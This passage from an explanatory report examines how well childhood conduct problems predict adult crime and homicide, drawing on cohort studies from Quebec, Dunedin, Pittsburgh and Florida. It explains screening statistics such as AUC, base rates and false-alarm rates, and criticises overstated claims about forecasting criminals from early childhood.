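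Estimates for Christchurch are less certain. The Sainsbury Centre estimated that the worst-behaved 5% committed 30% of the crime. It had no count of all the crimes in the cohort, so it combined the number of people arrested or convicted with the number imprisoned, giving more weight to imprisonment. *Costs and longer-term savings of parenting programmes*, an economic model of such programmes, uses 21.7% for the same group. The Sainsbury Centre also calculated that people with any early conduct problems committed nearly 90% of the crime. That category includes children with mild problems and covers half the cohort, so it is a weaker predictor than the 90% figure suggests.

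### Which early signs add information

Once a teacher knows that a boy has serious conduct problems, further facts about him are useful only if they change the prediction of whether he will commit crimes later. Many facts associated with later crime do not change that prediction, because they are mostly associated with conduct problems too.

The number of symptoms helps predict violent crime. In Sweden, each additional symptom raised the risk by 22% for boys and 35% for girls, though the increase was uneven, and boys with one symptom were at no higher risk than boys with none. This fits Robins's finding about the variety of a child's misbehaviour.

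Conduct problems also predict adult crime among teenagers who are already in serious trouble. *Predictors of adult outcomes in clinically- and legally-ascertained youth with externalizing problems* (Border, Corley and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,205 young people aged 12 to 19 from treatment centres, court records and special schools in Denver and San Diego. The number of conduct-disorder symptoms at the start predicted both antisocial personality disorder and trouble with the law about nine years later. The researchers then tested whether substance problems, conflict at home, delinquent friends or a mother with antisocial personality improved the prediction. Many of these factors were related to the adult outcomes on their own, but each added little to a model that already included symptom count, age, sex and ethnicity. Intelligence test scores were the only consistent exception, and only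 for legal outcomes. Of the participants who were under 18 at the start, 68% reported an arrest after their eighteenth birthday, a far higher share than in any of the general cohorts.

Physical aggression and hyperactivity often occur in the same child, so researchers have to measure both to learn which one matters, as Pingault and colleagues did. Of the children whom both mothers and teachers rated as highly hyperactive, 28.0% later had a criminal charge, compared with 7.2% of those with low hyperactivity. After adjusting for aggression, inattention, sex and family adversity, the hazard ratio for high hyperactivity fell from 4.3 to 1.4, which could have been due to chance. Inattention no longer predicted crime. The hazard ratio for the most aggressive children fell from 7.7 to 3.4, but aggression still predicted crime in almost every check, whether mothers or teachers gave the ratings and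 whether the ratings dated from ages 6 and 7 or later.

An older study from California found a different result for hyperactivity. Babinski, Hartsough and Lambert (1999), in *Childhood conduct problems, hyperactivity-impulsivity, and inattention as predictors of adult criminal activity*, followed 305 people from about age 9 to 26. In the men, hyperactive and impulsive behaviour predicted arrest even after accounting for conduct problems. The Quebec study was nine times as large and measured aggression every year for seven years, so it could probably better separate the contribution of aggression from that of hyperactivity. But it measured hyperactivity mainly by restlessness and fidgeting, and acting without thinking may matter more. When the Quebec researchers added impulsive behaviour to the measure, the mothers' ratings from ages 8 to 12 did predict adult crime.

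Hyperactivity probably adds a little to the risk. *Functional Impairments and Adverse Outcomes Associated with ADHD*, a literature review, cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies that found an average correlation of about 0.15 between attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and crime or delinquency. The review also reports that 47% of Danish children with ADHD had a criminal conviction by adulthood. But that figure covers every kind of conviction, and many children with ADHD also have conduct problems.

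Callous-unemotional traits are a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings. *Predictive Validity of Adolescent Callous-Unemotional Traits and Conduct Problems* (Goulter, Oberth and colleagues, 2022) found that, for multiple adult outcomes, these traits added nothing to what conduct problems already predicted. The data came from 754 people in the high-risk Fast Track study and 585 in a lower-risk American sample, with the traits measured in adolescence and the outcomes 12 to 18 years later. At the last follow-up, when participants were in their early thirties, conduct problems predicted clinical levels of antisocial personality in both samples, while callous-unemotional traits did not predict them in either.

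One reason may be that the two scales overlap. The checklist for conduct problems includes an item on whether the young person feels no guilt after misbehaving, so its score already reflects some callousness. Callousness may still matter, because in the study's high-risk sample the effect of conduct problems on three outcomes depended on how callous the person was. The study also began in adolescence, which leaves open what callousness in a seven-year-old predicts. Still, a teacher who sees that a boy is unmoved by another child's tears has less reason than she may think to raise her estimate of his risk.

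The effect of early onset is harder to judge. The Sainsbury Centre reports that up to half of children whose conduct disorder starts before age 10 develop antisocial personality disorder, and that conduct disorder that starts later rarely continues past adolescence. It also cites the London cohort, in which 91% of those who first offended at 10 to 13 offended again, compared with 37% of those who started at 21 to 30. Part of that gap arises because the follow-up ended at 50, so a man who started at 12 had many more years to reoffend than a man who started at 28.

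In newer results, the age at which conduct problems start appears less important. *Mid-life outcomes of young people's antisocial behavior* (Popli, Maughan and Rowe, 2025) used parents' ratings of about 6,000 British people born in 1970, taken at ages 5, 10 and 16. Men whose serious problems first appeared at 16 or had lasted since childhood had more convictions and police cautions by 34 than men without such problems. Men whose problems had ended before 16 did not. An earlier meta-analysis by Bevilacqua and colleagues, summarised by Popli and colleagues, covered 13 studies and 10,633 people with an average age of 22.5. Risks were highest for people with early and persistent problems, but were also raised for late starters. Whether a boy still has serious problems at 16 may therefore matter more than whether he had them at 7, but this isn't known when a forecast is made at 7.

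### Girls

In most of the large cohorts, conduct problems multiplied the risk by about as much for girls as for boys. Fergusson and colleagues found similar links for both sexes in Christchurch. Pingault and colleagues, whose sample included about 1,340 girls, looked for a difference between the sexes in how well behaviour predicted crime and found none. In Sweden, the ratio for violent crime was somewhat higher for girls.

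Boys and girls differ in the base rate that early conduct problems multiply. In Quebec, 23.5% of the boys and 5.4% of the girls had a criminal charge by 25, so the same early sign is a false alarm much more often in girls. In the Swedish table, girls with five or more symptoms had a violent-crime rate of 7.2%, not far above the 5.6% for boys with no symptoms. A school that flagged children by expected risk of violence rather than by behaviour would treat a girl with many symptoms much like a boy with none.

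Two studies found no link between early conduct problems and later crime in women. Popli and colleagues found that antisocial behaviour in girls went with later distress and poorer well-being but not with convictions or cautions, and Babinski and colleagues could not predict women's arrests. Neither result is strong evidence that the link is absent. Babinski's California study had only 75 women. In Popli's British study, fewer than 5% of the girls, or roughly 140, had early and persistent problems, and convictions are so uncommon among women that a link would be easy to miss in a group of that size.

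### Forecasting crime and preventing it

None of this shows that conduct problems cause adult crime. Children who hit and steal are more likely than others to be poor and to have parents with mental health or criminal problems. In the twin cohort, children exposed to violence at home were 2.2 times as likely to develop severe conduct problems. A violent home could lead someone to fight at seven and commit assault at twenty-five, even if the early fighting had no effect on the later assault.

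Researchers try to separate these paths by comparing children who differ in conduct problems but are alike in other measured ways, a method called adjustment. In Quebec, aggression remained a strong predictor after adjustment, though the hazard ratio fell by more than half. In Christchurch, the link with crime remained after adjustment for family background and schooling, but the link with poor education and unemployment did not. Popli and colleagues adjusted for parents' education and occupation, family stability, the mother's distress and the child's reading scores, and their results hardly changed.

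Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that researchers have measured. Comparing twins is stricter because they share a household and, if identical, their genes. Wertz and colleagues studied pairs in which only one twin had a history of severe conduct problems. They counted ten kinds of poor functioning at 18, including convictions, daily smoking, heavy drinking and social isolation. The twin with the history still tended to do worse, but the difference was smaller than between unrelated children. Family factors therefore explain part of the link but probably not all of it, at least for this broad measure. Something that affected only one twin could also contribute to the link. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of an early head injury, which might cause both the childhood behaviour and the later problems.

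A forecaster can ignore most of this. If 43% of highly aggressive children in Quebec face a charge, that is the best estimate for the next such child from the same schools, whatever the reason. To use the adjusted figure instead would be a mistake, because it describes an imaginary child who is as aggressive as the real one but has an average family. The forecaster wants every fact that improves the estimate, including poverty and sex, which no programme for seven-year-olds is going to change. (Whether it is fair to use such facts against a person is a separate matter.)

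A policymaker deciding whether to pay for treatment needs to know how much crime it would prevent, which is less than the share committed by people who had early conduct problems. In Christchurch, the worst-behaved 5% are estimated to commit 21.7% of the crime. If a programme cured them all, they would presumably still offend at the same rate as everyone else, which would come to about 4% of the present total. Crime would therefore fall by about 18%, and only if conduct problems caused the whole difference and the programme reached every one of those children and worked perfectly. The Sainsbury Centre's claim that nothing would do more to reduce crime than wider use of such programmes goes well beyond what a cohort study can support.

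Randomised trials are better evidence for that decision because chance decides which families get help, so differences in poverty, genes and intelligence tend to even out. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development's *Conduct Problems* (2009), a report by an expert group that included the directors of the Christchurch and Dunedin studies, recommended only programmes that had succeeded in at least two such trials. It gave the highest priority to children aged 3 to 7, for whom parent training had worked best. The group advised against screening the whole population for conduct problems until there were enough services to treat the children identified, and preferred to start with children already known to schools and agencies. One of its reasons for treating conduct problems was that they were already causing stress to the children and the people around them, which does not depend on any forecast.

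## How accurately screening sorts individual children

A school with a few places in a treatment programme has to choose which children get them. Screening applies the group rates from cohort studies to individual children. Adults rate every child, and those who score above a chosen cut-off count as high risk.

### From first grade to a conviction at 25

The strongest evidence for early screening comes from Fast Track, an American project that recruited high-risk kindergarten children in the early 1990s. Teachers and parents rated the children's disruptive behaviour at the end of kindergarten and first grade. In a 2019 analysis, the project's researchers compared these ratings with criminal convictions up to age 25. Five of the six combinations of rater and year they tried met their standards for both sensitivity and specificity.

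The researchers concluded that such screens "perform remarkably well" in predicting convictions 20 years later. That is fair as a statement about human development, since a first-grade teacher's opinion of a six-year-old does help predict the child's court record as an adult.

"Remarkably well" best describes the screens' accuracy for boys in high-crime districts, and a school in a quiet suburb can't assume the same accuracy. The researchers chose schools in Durham, Nashville, Seattle and rural Pennsylvania for their poverty and crime rates. Where many children will later be convicted, a flag is right more often for that reason alone. The screens also worked better at the sites with more convictions, where one rating by one teacher was enough, and better for boys than for girls, who had fewer convictions.

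Sensitivity and specificity also changed from site to site, which is consistent with Singh's warning about base rates. One possible reason is that a statistical model may flag everyone whose estimated risk is above a fixed level. Few girls will reach that level, so the model will miss most of the girls who are later convicted. Policing could also contribute, because a correct forecast that a boy will offend counts as an error if the police overlook his offences.

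The outcome was a conviction of any kind, so a shoplifter counted as much as an armed robber. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well a first-grade teacher can pick out a future violent offender.

A screen can meet a standard for sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong about most of the children it flags. If 150 of 1,000 children will have the outcome, a screen with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 105 of those 150 and 255 of the other 850, so 71% of the 360 flagged children are false positives.

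### A harder standard over thirty months

*Predicting conduct problems* (1999) applied a standard closer to what a school needs. The researchers used ratings of disruptive behaviour in kindergarten and first grade to predict which children would have conduct problems 30 months later. The children came from the general population rather than a clinic, and at most 15% of them had conduct problems at follow-up. The researchers decided in advance that the screen should find at least half of the children with later problems, and that at least half of the children it flagged should later have them.

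The behaviour ratings fell short on both measures. Adding other facts about the child and the family improved both, but not enough to raise them above 50%.

This should have been easier than Fast Track's task, because the forecast covered less than three years and predicted more of the same kind of behaviour. The researchers also found that children's behaviour was substantially stable over the period. Screening can still sort children poorly when their behaviour is stable, because a cut-off turns small changes into errors. A boy who scores just above the line at five and just below it at eight has hardly changed, but he counts as a false alarm. There are many such boys, because far more children score near the line than well above it.

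The two studies are compatible. The imaginary list of 360 names would meet a standard of 70% sensitivity and specificity but fail the 1999 standard of 50%, because only 29% of the flagged children have the outcome. The 1999 test is more informative for an ordinary school because it measured how often flags were correct among children from a general population. Its 50% threshold is still arbitrary, because the number of false alarms a school can tolerate depends on what it does with the flagged children.

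### How accuracy changes with the child's age

Augustyn, Loughran and colleagues (2020), in *How Early Is Too Early?*, measured how much extra years of observation help to identify persistently aggressive children. They used yearly measures of aggression for 334 children from age 6 to 13 to find a group whose aggression was high and stayed high. Then they tried to identify the members of that group using only the measures from the early years.

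Screening with measures from ages 6 and 7 had a sensitivity below 70%, so it missed more than three in ten of the persistently aggressive children. Sensitivity didn't pass 90% until the screening included measures up to age 12. Persistent anxiety and depression were easier to recognise early, with sensitivity passing 90% by age 9. The false-positive rate was below 5% at every age.

These figures look much better than those from 1999, but the test was easier because the early measures were part of the pattern the researchers were trying to predict. By age 12, the researchers had seven of the eight yearly measures that defined the persistently aggressive group, so they had only one year left to predict. The study also ended at 13, so it does not show who would offend as an adult. It is most useful as evidence about screening at school entry. Two years of measures were not enough to find many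 of the persistently aggressive children, even though those measures were used to define the group.

Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, a large share of the children a screen flags can be false positives. If 30 of the 334 children belonged to the persistent group, for example, a screen with 70% sensitivity would correctly flag 21 of them and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 304.

Predictions from official records show a similar improvement with age, but from a much lower starting point. BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, Australia, built models to predict which members of a birth cohort would come into contact with the criminal justice system before they turned 18. The models found 11% of these children from information available at birth and 21% from information available at age 12.

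Researchers have linked behaviour at age three to adult crime, but the link falls far short of identifying which children will offend. PsychiatryOnline describes a study by Stevenson and Goodman in which 81 people, 10% of those followed from age three, had adult convictions. Temper tantrums, overactivity and disobedience at three were each associated with a higher chance of conviction. But only 26 of the 81, about 3% of the whole group, had a conviction for violence, whereas a great many three-year-olds have tantrums.

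Early screening is therefore least accurate at the ages when, according to New Zealand's expert group, parent training works best. Augustyn and colleagues recommend assessing children repeatedly as they grow up. A girl flagged at six could then come off the list at eight, and a boy the first screen missed could be added. Reassessment helps only if adults update the list and the girl's first-grade label doesn't follow her to her next school.

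### The Dunedin forecast

One childhood forecast seems far more accurate than any of these. *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2016) used the Dunedin cohort to predict which people would cost society the most by age 38. It covered eight kinds of cost: welfare benefits, children living without their biological father, smoking, excess weight, nights in hospital, prescriptions, injury claims and criminal convictions. The high-cost group for each was meant to be the fifth of the cohort that accounted for most of the total.

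They predicted membership of these groups from four childhood risks: growing up in a poor family, maltreatment, low IQ and low self-control. The AUC for the crime group was 0.77.

The high-cost group for crime seems to have included everyone with at least one conviction since age 15, not counting routine traffic offences. Percentages in the study's supplement imply that the group had about 255 of the 940 people analysed, or 27% rather than a fifth. The 188 people with the most convictions had 97% of the cohort's 2,141 convictions, which leaves about 64 for the other 67 members of the group, or roughly one each. The AUC of 0.77 measures how well the model identified people with any conviction, not violent offenders specifically.

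The four risks also account for only part of the AUC of 0.77, because the model included each person's sex and the time they had spent outside New Zealand. Men made up 76% of the high-cost crime group and about 43% of everyone else, so predicting from sex alone would have given an AUC of about 0.66. Models that combined sex and time abroad with just one of the four risks had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on the risk.

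The model looks more accurate than a real screen could be because it includes how long participants lived abroad as adults, which nobody screening a ten-year-old can know. The researchers had a sensible reason to include this. A man who spends ten years in London has fewer chances to appear in New Zealand's records, and ignoring his absence would obscure the link between his childhood and his behaviour. The maltreatment measure has a similar problem, since it includes physical and sexual abuse that participants reported only as adults.

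### Where the 0.87 comes from

The study's best-known figure, an AUC of 0.87, has even less to do with crime. The researchers counted how many of the eight high-cost groups each person belonged to, then compared the 207 people in three or more groups with the 284 in none. That left out the 449 people in one or two groups, almost half of the cohort.

Screening looks more accurate when a study leaves out children whose later outcomes fall between the extremes, because the remaining groups are easier to tell apart. A school can't leave these children out before screening, because their outcomes aren't known yet.

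*A small segment of the population with large economic burden*, the supplement to Caspi et al.'s paper, gives results for other ways of running the comparison. In one, a statistical procedure divided all 940 people into a low-cost group of 783 and a high-cost group of 157.

| Comparison | AUC from four childhood risks | AUC from an examination at age 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No high-cost groups against one | 0.67 | 0.62 |
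| No high-cost groups against two | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| No high-cost groups against three or more | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| The same, ignoring time abroad | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Everyone, divided into low and high cost | 0.81 | 0.73 |

An AUC of 0.81 or 0.83 is high for a forecast from childhood to age 38. The researchers wanted to know whether childhood disadvantage is strongly connected to later costs, and it clearly is. But they predicted economic burden, which included crime among other costs. A heavy smoker who lives on benefits and spends many nights in hospital would belong to three high-cost groups without ever breaking the law. When the researchers left crime out of the count, the AUC remained 0.87.

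### Toddlers in the headlines

The 45-minute examination at age three covered neurological signs such as reflexes and gait, as well as vocabulary, understanding of language and motor skills. The examiner then rated how restless, impulsive and easily frustrated the child had been. The researchers combined the results into one score that they called "brain health".

The model's AUC of 0.79 means that, given one child who grew up to belong to several high-cost groups and one who grew up to belong to none, it would correctly identify which was which about 80% of the time. This is easy to misread as a claim that the examination is right about 80% of children. A paediatrician has to judge each child individually, without a second child known to have the opposite outcome for comparison.

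The news site Quartz presented the study as "disturbingly accurate brain science" that could identify potential criminals as toddlers. In *Neuroscience Spots Potential Criminals In Pre-School?*, a post on *Discover* magazine's website, Neuroskeptic (2016) objected that the examination involved no brain scans or blood tests, and that the link with crime was small. Neuroskeptic also pointed out that the score might add nothing to what a family's social class already predicted. One of the researchers had told Quartz that the results were similar without the children below the poverty line, but as Neuroskeptic noted, that doesn't settle the question, because the remaining families still ranged from modest to rich.

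The headline's main mistake was to treat the 0.79 as a figure for crime. The AUC for crime alone was 0.72, in a model that again included sex and time abroad. The risk ratio for the examination itself was 1.19 per standard deviation. Neuroskeptic read this as a 19% higher risk for children with poor scores than for children with good ones, which slightly understates the difference. If an average child had a 27% chance of a conviction, a child who scored one standard deviation worse would have a chance of about 32%, and one who scored one standard deviation better about 23%. The difference is real, but a parent who learned whether a toddler had scored above or below average would know almost nothing new about whether the child would be convicted.

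Caspi and colleagues anticipated some of this. They warned that people could use the findings to stigmatise the high-cost group, and argued that its members had started life with a handicap and deserved help. But they also wrote that such people "can be identified as children with reasonable accuracy", and the headline went only slightly further.

### What an AUC of 0.75 means for a list of names

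An AUC measures how well a screen ranks pairs of children, one who will have the outcome and one who will not, but a school has to decide which children to flag from a whole list. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children will have the outcome and that the screen has an AUC of 0.75. Suppose also that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for the 100 centred on a higher score. The number of mistakes then depends on how many children the school flags.

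| Children flagged | Have the outcome | Never have it | Share of flags that are right | Children with the outcome missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 31 | 38% | 81 |
| 100 | 32 | 68 | 32% | 68 |
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% | 50 |
| 400 | 73 | 327 | 18% | 27 |

The screen is much better than chance. Of 100 children it flags, 32 will have the outcome, compared with about 10 of 100 picked at random. But however long the list is, most of the children on it will never have the outcome. A shorter list is more accurate but misses four-fifths of the children who will. To find three-quarters of them, the school has to flag 400 children, and more than four in five of those will be false alarms.

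Real data give similar results. The aggression groups that Pingault and colleagues found in Quebec have an AUC of about 0.72 when treated as a four-level risk score. In the top group, 43% were charged, which is a little higher than the matching figure in the table, mainly because charges were more common in Quebec than the outcome is in the example.

BOCSAR's models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.83, which the bureau calls "acceptable". They flagged only 1 to 2% of the cohort, and 32 to 55% of those flagged later had contact with the justice system, depending on the age at which the models made the prediction. Because the models flagged so few people, they missed 79 to 89% of the young people who later had such contact.

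The bureau also reports that the models classified roughly 95% of the whole cohort correctly. Flagging nobody would have been about as accurate, because the bureau's other figures imply that only about 5% had any contact with the justice system.

For Aboriginal young people, accuracy was as much as 22% lower. Part of that gap may arise because a group with more justice-system contact has fewer people for whom "no contact" is the correct prediction, which can lower accuracy even if the model ranks people equally well. The model may also rank Aboriginal young people less well. Either way, the 95% doesn't apply to them, and they are among the people such a model would affect most.

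### Testing a model on the children it was built from

All of these figures can be too high if researchers test a model on the same people they used to build it. For example, a researcher might follow a class of 50 children, five of whom are later convicted, and notice that those five were born on the 3rd, 11th, 14th, 20th and 27th of the month. If she flagged every child in the class born on one of those days, she would identify all five and wrongly flag only seven or eight of the other 45, giving an AUC of about 0.92. In another class, the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.5, because she based it on five particular children and the day of the month they were born has nothing to do with crime.

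A computer fits a model by choosing the weights that best separate the people in the data who have the outcome from those who don't, and some of that separation is luck. More of it is luck when the model can draw on many facts or when few people have the outcome. Choosing the cut-off that worked best, or reporting the best of several models, adds more luck.

The usual remedy is to build the model without some of the people in the sample, then test it on them. Researchers can set aside a third of the sample, or they can use cross-validation, which might divide the sample into ten parts and predict each part with a model built on the other nine. Both methods correct for weights that fit the sample partly by chance, but everyone in the sample still comes from the same schools, the same police force and the same years. To learn whether a screen works in other places or times, researchers have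 to try it unchanged on children from another place or a later generation.

Caspi and colleagues calculated their AUCs from the same 940 people they had used to set the model's weights. This probably inflated the AUCs only slightly, since the model for crime had just six predictors and about 255 people had the outcome. A larger doubt is whether the result would hold outside the one New Zealand city they studied, or for people born after the early 1970s. The researchers raise this doubt and ask others to repeat the analysis elsewhere.

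The same ratings, made by the same method in the same years, predicted convictions better at some of Fast Track's four sites than at others. A cut-off that worked in one district might therefore flag too many or too few children in another.

Checking a screen's accuracy in a new place also takes a long time. A school district that rates its first-graders this year to forecast convictions by age 25 will have to wait almost two decades to find out whether the forecasts were right. It will then be using the result to judge children who were not yet born when it did the ratings.

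## False alarms when the predicted harm is rare

The screens in these cohorts mostly predicted fairly common outcomes, such as a criminal conviction of any kind. Many people fear that a violent child will one day kill someone, which is much rarer. The rarer the outcome, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms, even if the test is just as good at distinguishing people who will do the harm from those who won't.

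### One test and three outcomes

The positive predictive value depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction is the share of the whole population that the test flags correctly. The bottom is the share that it flags, whether correctly or wrongly.

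Suppose a city tests 4,000 boys, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, whichever outcome the city wants to predict.

| Base rate of the outcome | Boys who will have it | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,200 | 900 | 700 | 56% |
| 5% | 200 | 150 | 950 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 15 | 995 | 1.5% |

In every row, the test flags three-quarters of the boys who will have the outcome and a quarter of those who won't. When only 20 of the 4,000 boys will have it, the test flags 15 of them, along with 995 boys who won't.

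Even at a base rate of 0.5%, the flag is informative. A flagged boy is very unlikely to have the outcome (1.5%), but he is still about nine times as likely to have it as an unflagged boy (0.17%).

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made this argument in 1955, and warned that people who use a test can make more mistakes than if they ignored it. At a base rate of 30%, the test misjudges 1,000 boys, while someone who predicted that no boy would have the outcome would misjudge 1,200. At 5%, the test still misjudges 1,000 boys, but predicting "no" for everyone misjudges only 200. (This counts a missed offender and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept.)

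The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 75 ÷ 25, or 3. At a base rate of 30%, a flag raises the odds from 3:7 to 9:7. At 0.5%, it raises them from 1:199 to 3:199. A company that scans millions of chatbot users for would-be killers starts from even lower odds.

### Future killers among 1,517 Pittsburgh boys

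The best evidence comes from the Pittsburgh Youth Study, because its researchers had assessed the boys for years before any of them killed anyone. They used reports from boys, parents and teachers to identify the most antisocial 30% of boys in the city's public schools, then added a random selection of the others. Homicide was therefore probably more common in the sample than among Pittsburgh schoolboys in general.

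Loeber, Pardini and colleagues (2005), in *The Prediction of Violence and Homicide in Young Men*, reported that courts had convicted 33 of the 1,517 boys of homicide and another 193 of serious violence. A further 498 had admitted serious violence to the researchers. These 724 violent young men made up almost half of the sample, and fewer than one in twenty of them had a homicide conviction.

The researchers looked for risk factors in the boys, their families, their schools and their demographic backgrounds. *Prospective Prediction of Juvenile Homicide/Attempted Homicide among Early-Onset Juvenile Offenders* (Baglivio and Wolff, 2017) lists the ones that distinguished the killers from the other violent boys. The killers were more likely to carry a weapon, sell hard drugs, fight in gangs, have delinquent friends and have a diagnosis of conduct disorder. They were also more likely to have repeated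 a school year, to come from a family on welfare and to be Black. Several of these factors are teenage behaviours, so a teacher could not have used them to judge a seven-year-old.

Violent boys with four or more of the homicide risk factors had 14.48 times the odds of killing that other violent boys had. In the violent group as a whole, 33 killed and 691 did not, which is odds of about 1 to 21. Because the whole group includes the higher-risk boys, its odds are at least as high as those of the boys with fewer than four risk factors. The odds for boys with four or more were therefore at most 14.48 times the group's odds, which is a chance of at most 41%. So however many boys had four or more risk factors, at least 59% of them had no homicide conviction.

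The true share of false alarms was probably higher. If the rule identified two-thirds of the killers, for example, the same odds ratio implies that it flagged 22 killers and about 84 other violent boys, so 79% of those flagged were false alarms. Picking out the killers was also easier than real forecasting, because all the boys were already known to have become violent, which a forecaster can't know in advance.

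For serious violence in general, the odds ratio for boys with four or more risk factors was 6.05, much lower than for homicide, but a flag would have been right far more often. If a third of the boys had that many factors, and the outcome included the violence they admitted, about 76% of the flagged boys became violent, compared with 34% of the others. Their odds were six times as high, but their chance of becoming violent was only a little more than twice as high. Most boys flagged for homicide would not have killed anyone, despite the higher odds ratio, because homicide was rare in this sample and violence was common.

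### How many of the flags were wrong

Thirty-three of the boys became killers and 1,484 did not. For half of the flagged boys to become killers, the rule would have to flag as many future killers as other boys. Because the other boys outnumbered the future killers by about 45 to 1, the flag would have to be about 45 times as common among the future killers. Even a rule that flagged all 33 could wrongly flag no more than 33 of the others, or 2.2% of them.

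Early arrest was nowhere near this standard. By the time of a later analysis, 37 of 1,512 boys had killed someone. Baglivio and Wolff report that 70% of them had a first arrest by age 14, compared with 28% of the control group. The sign was thus 2.5 times as common among future killers, when it needed to be about 40 times as common. If the 28% applies to all the other 1,475 boys, a list of those arrested by 14 would look roughly like this:

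| | Later homicide conviction | No homicide conviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested by 14 | 26 | 413 | 439 |
| Not arrested by 14 | 11 | 1,062 | 1,073 |
| Total | 37 | 1,475 | 1,512 |

About 94% of the boys on the list would be false alarms, and the list would still miss 11 killers.

A score that combines many facts about each boy can still produce many false alarms. In *Young Homicide Offenders and Victims*, Loeber and Farrington (2011) used 21 background factors, 19 behavioural factors, and crimes and arrests up to age 14, and found that the risk of homicide rose with the number of factors. In her foreword to the book, the criminologist Kathleen Heide describes the false-positive error as "very high" and adds that the score missed perhaps 40% of the killers. If it correctly flagged the other 22, more than 22 false alarms among the remaining 1,480 boys would make most of its flags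 wrong.

Farrington, Loeber and Berg (2012) also found in *Young Men Who Kill* that risk increased with the number of factors. Each behavioural sign was a weak predictor on its own. *The Unpredictability of Murder* (DeLisi, Piquero and Cardwell, 2014) reports odds ratios from 1.9 to 4.9 for signs such as truancy, school suspension and cruelty to people. Even an odds ratio of 4.9 can't raise a Pittsburgh boy's chance of a homicide conviction above about 11%.

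There were so many false alarms partly because future killers looked much like other violent boys. In a 2016 paper, Ahonen and Loeber tested 28 risk factors measured at ages 11 to 13. Twenty-three of them predicted a conviction for violence, and largely the same factors predicted homicide. A score built from such factors mostly picks out boys who become violent men, few of whom kill. In the 2005 figures, even a perfect forecast of convictions for homicide or other serious violence would have flagged 226 boys, 193 of whom (85%) had not killed anyone.

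Boys who went on to kill also resembled those who became homicide victims. Thirty-nine of the Pittsburgh boys died by homicide, slightly more than were convicted of it, and Loeber and Farrington could predict the victims almost as well as the killers from the same kinds of facts. A boy on a list of potential killers may therefore be about as likely to die by homicide as to commit it.

### Children first arrested by the age of 12

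One way to reduce false alarms is to look only at a group in which the outcome should be more common. Baglivio and Wolff tried this in Florida with children first arrested at 12 or younger. They began with 9,073 children and kept the 5,908 who had a formal risk assessment within 90 days of that arrest. For most of the excluded children, a judge or prosecutor had decided against formal processing, so the study covered the cases that officials took more seriously.

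Of the 5,908 children, 24 (0.4%) were charged with homicide or attempted homicide before they turned 18. This rate is lower than Pittsburgh's, mainly because the follow-up ended at 18. About seven of the 37 Pittsburgh killers were under 18 at the time, which is 0.5% of that sample. The Florida group also included girls (30%). A forecaster trying to identify which arrested 12-year-olds will face such a charge as minors would therefore have to pick out about one child in 246.

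Even flagging children with a first arrest for a violent felony would have produced mostly false alarms. There were 952 such children. If all 24 later suspects had been among them, 97% of the flags would still have been wrong. The odds ratio was only about 2.7, which suggests that roughly eight of the 24 were in the group. In that case, more than 99% of the flags would have been wrong, and two-thirds of the later suspects would not have been flagged.

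The largest odds ratio in the study, 18.5, was for children with a history of self-harm, but there were only 45 such children. The margin of error ran from 1.7 to 206, so the true link could be slight or very large. If the 18.5 estimate were accurate, a history of self-harm would raise a typical child's chance of a homicide charge to about 7%. The next largest odds ratio, 10.5, was for having a parent or guardian with a mental illness, which was true of only 86 children.

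Baglivio and Wolff tested 21 possible predictors on only 24 cases, so some of the links they found may be due to chance, and they may have missed some real ones. School behaviour, truancy and grades did not predict a charge in Florida, although suspension and truancy were among the predictors in Pittsburgh. Black children in Florida had about four times the odds of a charge. The researchers had no data on family income or neighbourhood, and suspected that race was partly standing in for them. In Pittsburgh, race no longer predicted homicide convictions after accounting for other risk factors.

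Another drawback of narrowing the group is that its members already share many of the signs that would separate them from other children. DeLisi and colleagues compared 18 young people charged with homicide with 1,336 others who had committed serious offences in Philadelphia and Phoenix. Five of the 43 characteristics they examined differed between the groups, and only two, lower IQ and more exposure to violence, still differed when they tested the five together. The researchers measured the 18 after they had been charged, so telling them apart from the others should have been easier than predicting years ahead who would kill.

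The Criminal Justice Coordinating Council (CJCC) in Washington, DC, had a similar result in a study of young adults convicted of homicide or attempted homicide. When it tested substance use disorders and juvenile weapons arrests together in one model, they were only marginally related to homicide, and the council judged the model's predictive power unacceptable.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed killers

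As with the school's list of names, a stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more of the people who will cause the predicted harm. When that harm is as rare as homicide, most of the names on a list can be false alarms even with a very strict cut-off.

For example, suppose a score ranked the Pittsburgh boys with an AUC of 0.80, and the scores of killers and of the other boys followed bell curves of the same width. A cut-off that flagged 12 boys would catch three killers and miss 30. A cut-off that flagged 255 would catch 19 and miss 14. With the stricter cut-off, 75% of the flagged boys would be false alarms instead of 93%, but it would find fewer than one killer in ten.

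Real counts from a large group show how common false alarms can be. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) tried to predict which adults under supervision in Philadelphia would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. These were short-range forecasts about adults with criminal records, so they don't show how well children's behaviour predicts violence, but the base rate of 1.1% was close to Pittsburgh's. The researchers applied two statistical methods to the same 30,000 cases. The table's first and last rows show the two extremes for comparison.

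| Method | People flagged | Later charged | False alarms | Charged but missed | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 322 | – |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 1 | 1 | 321 | 50% |
| Random forests | 1,901 | 137 | 1,764 | 185 | 7% |
| Flag everyone | 30,000 | 322 | 29,678 | 0 | 1% |

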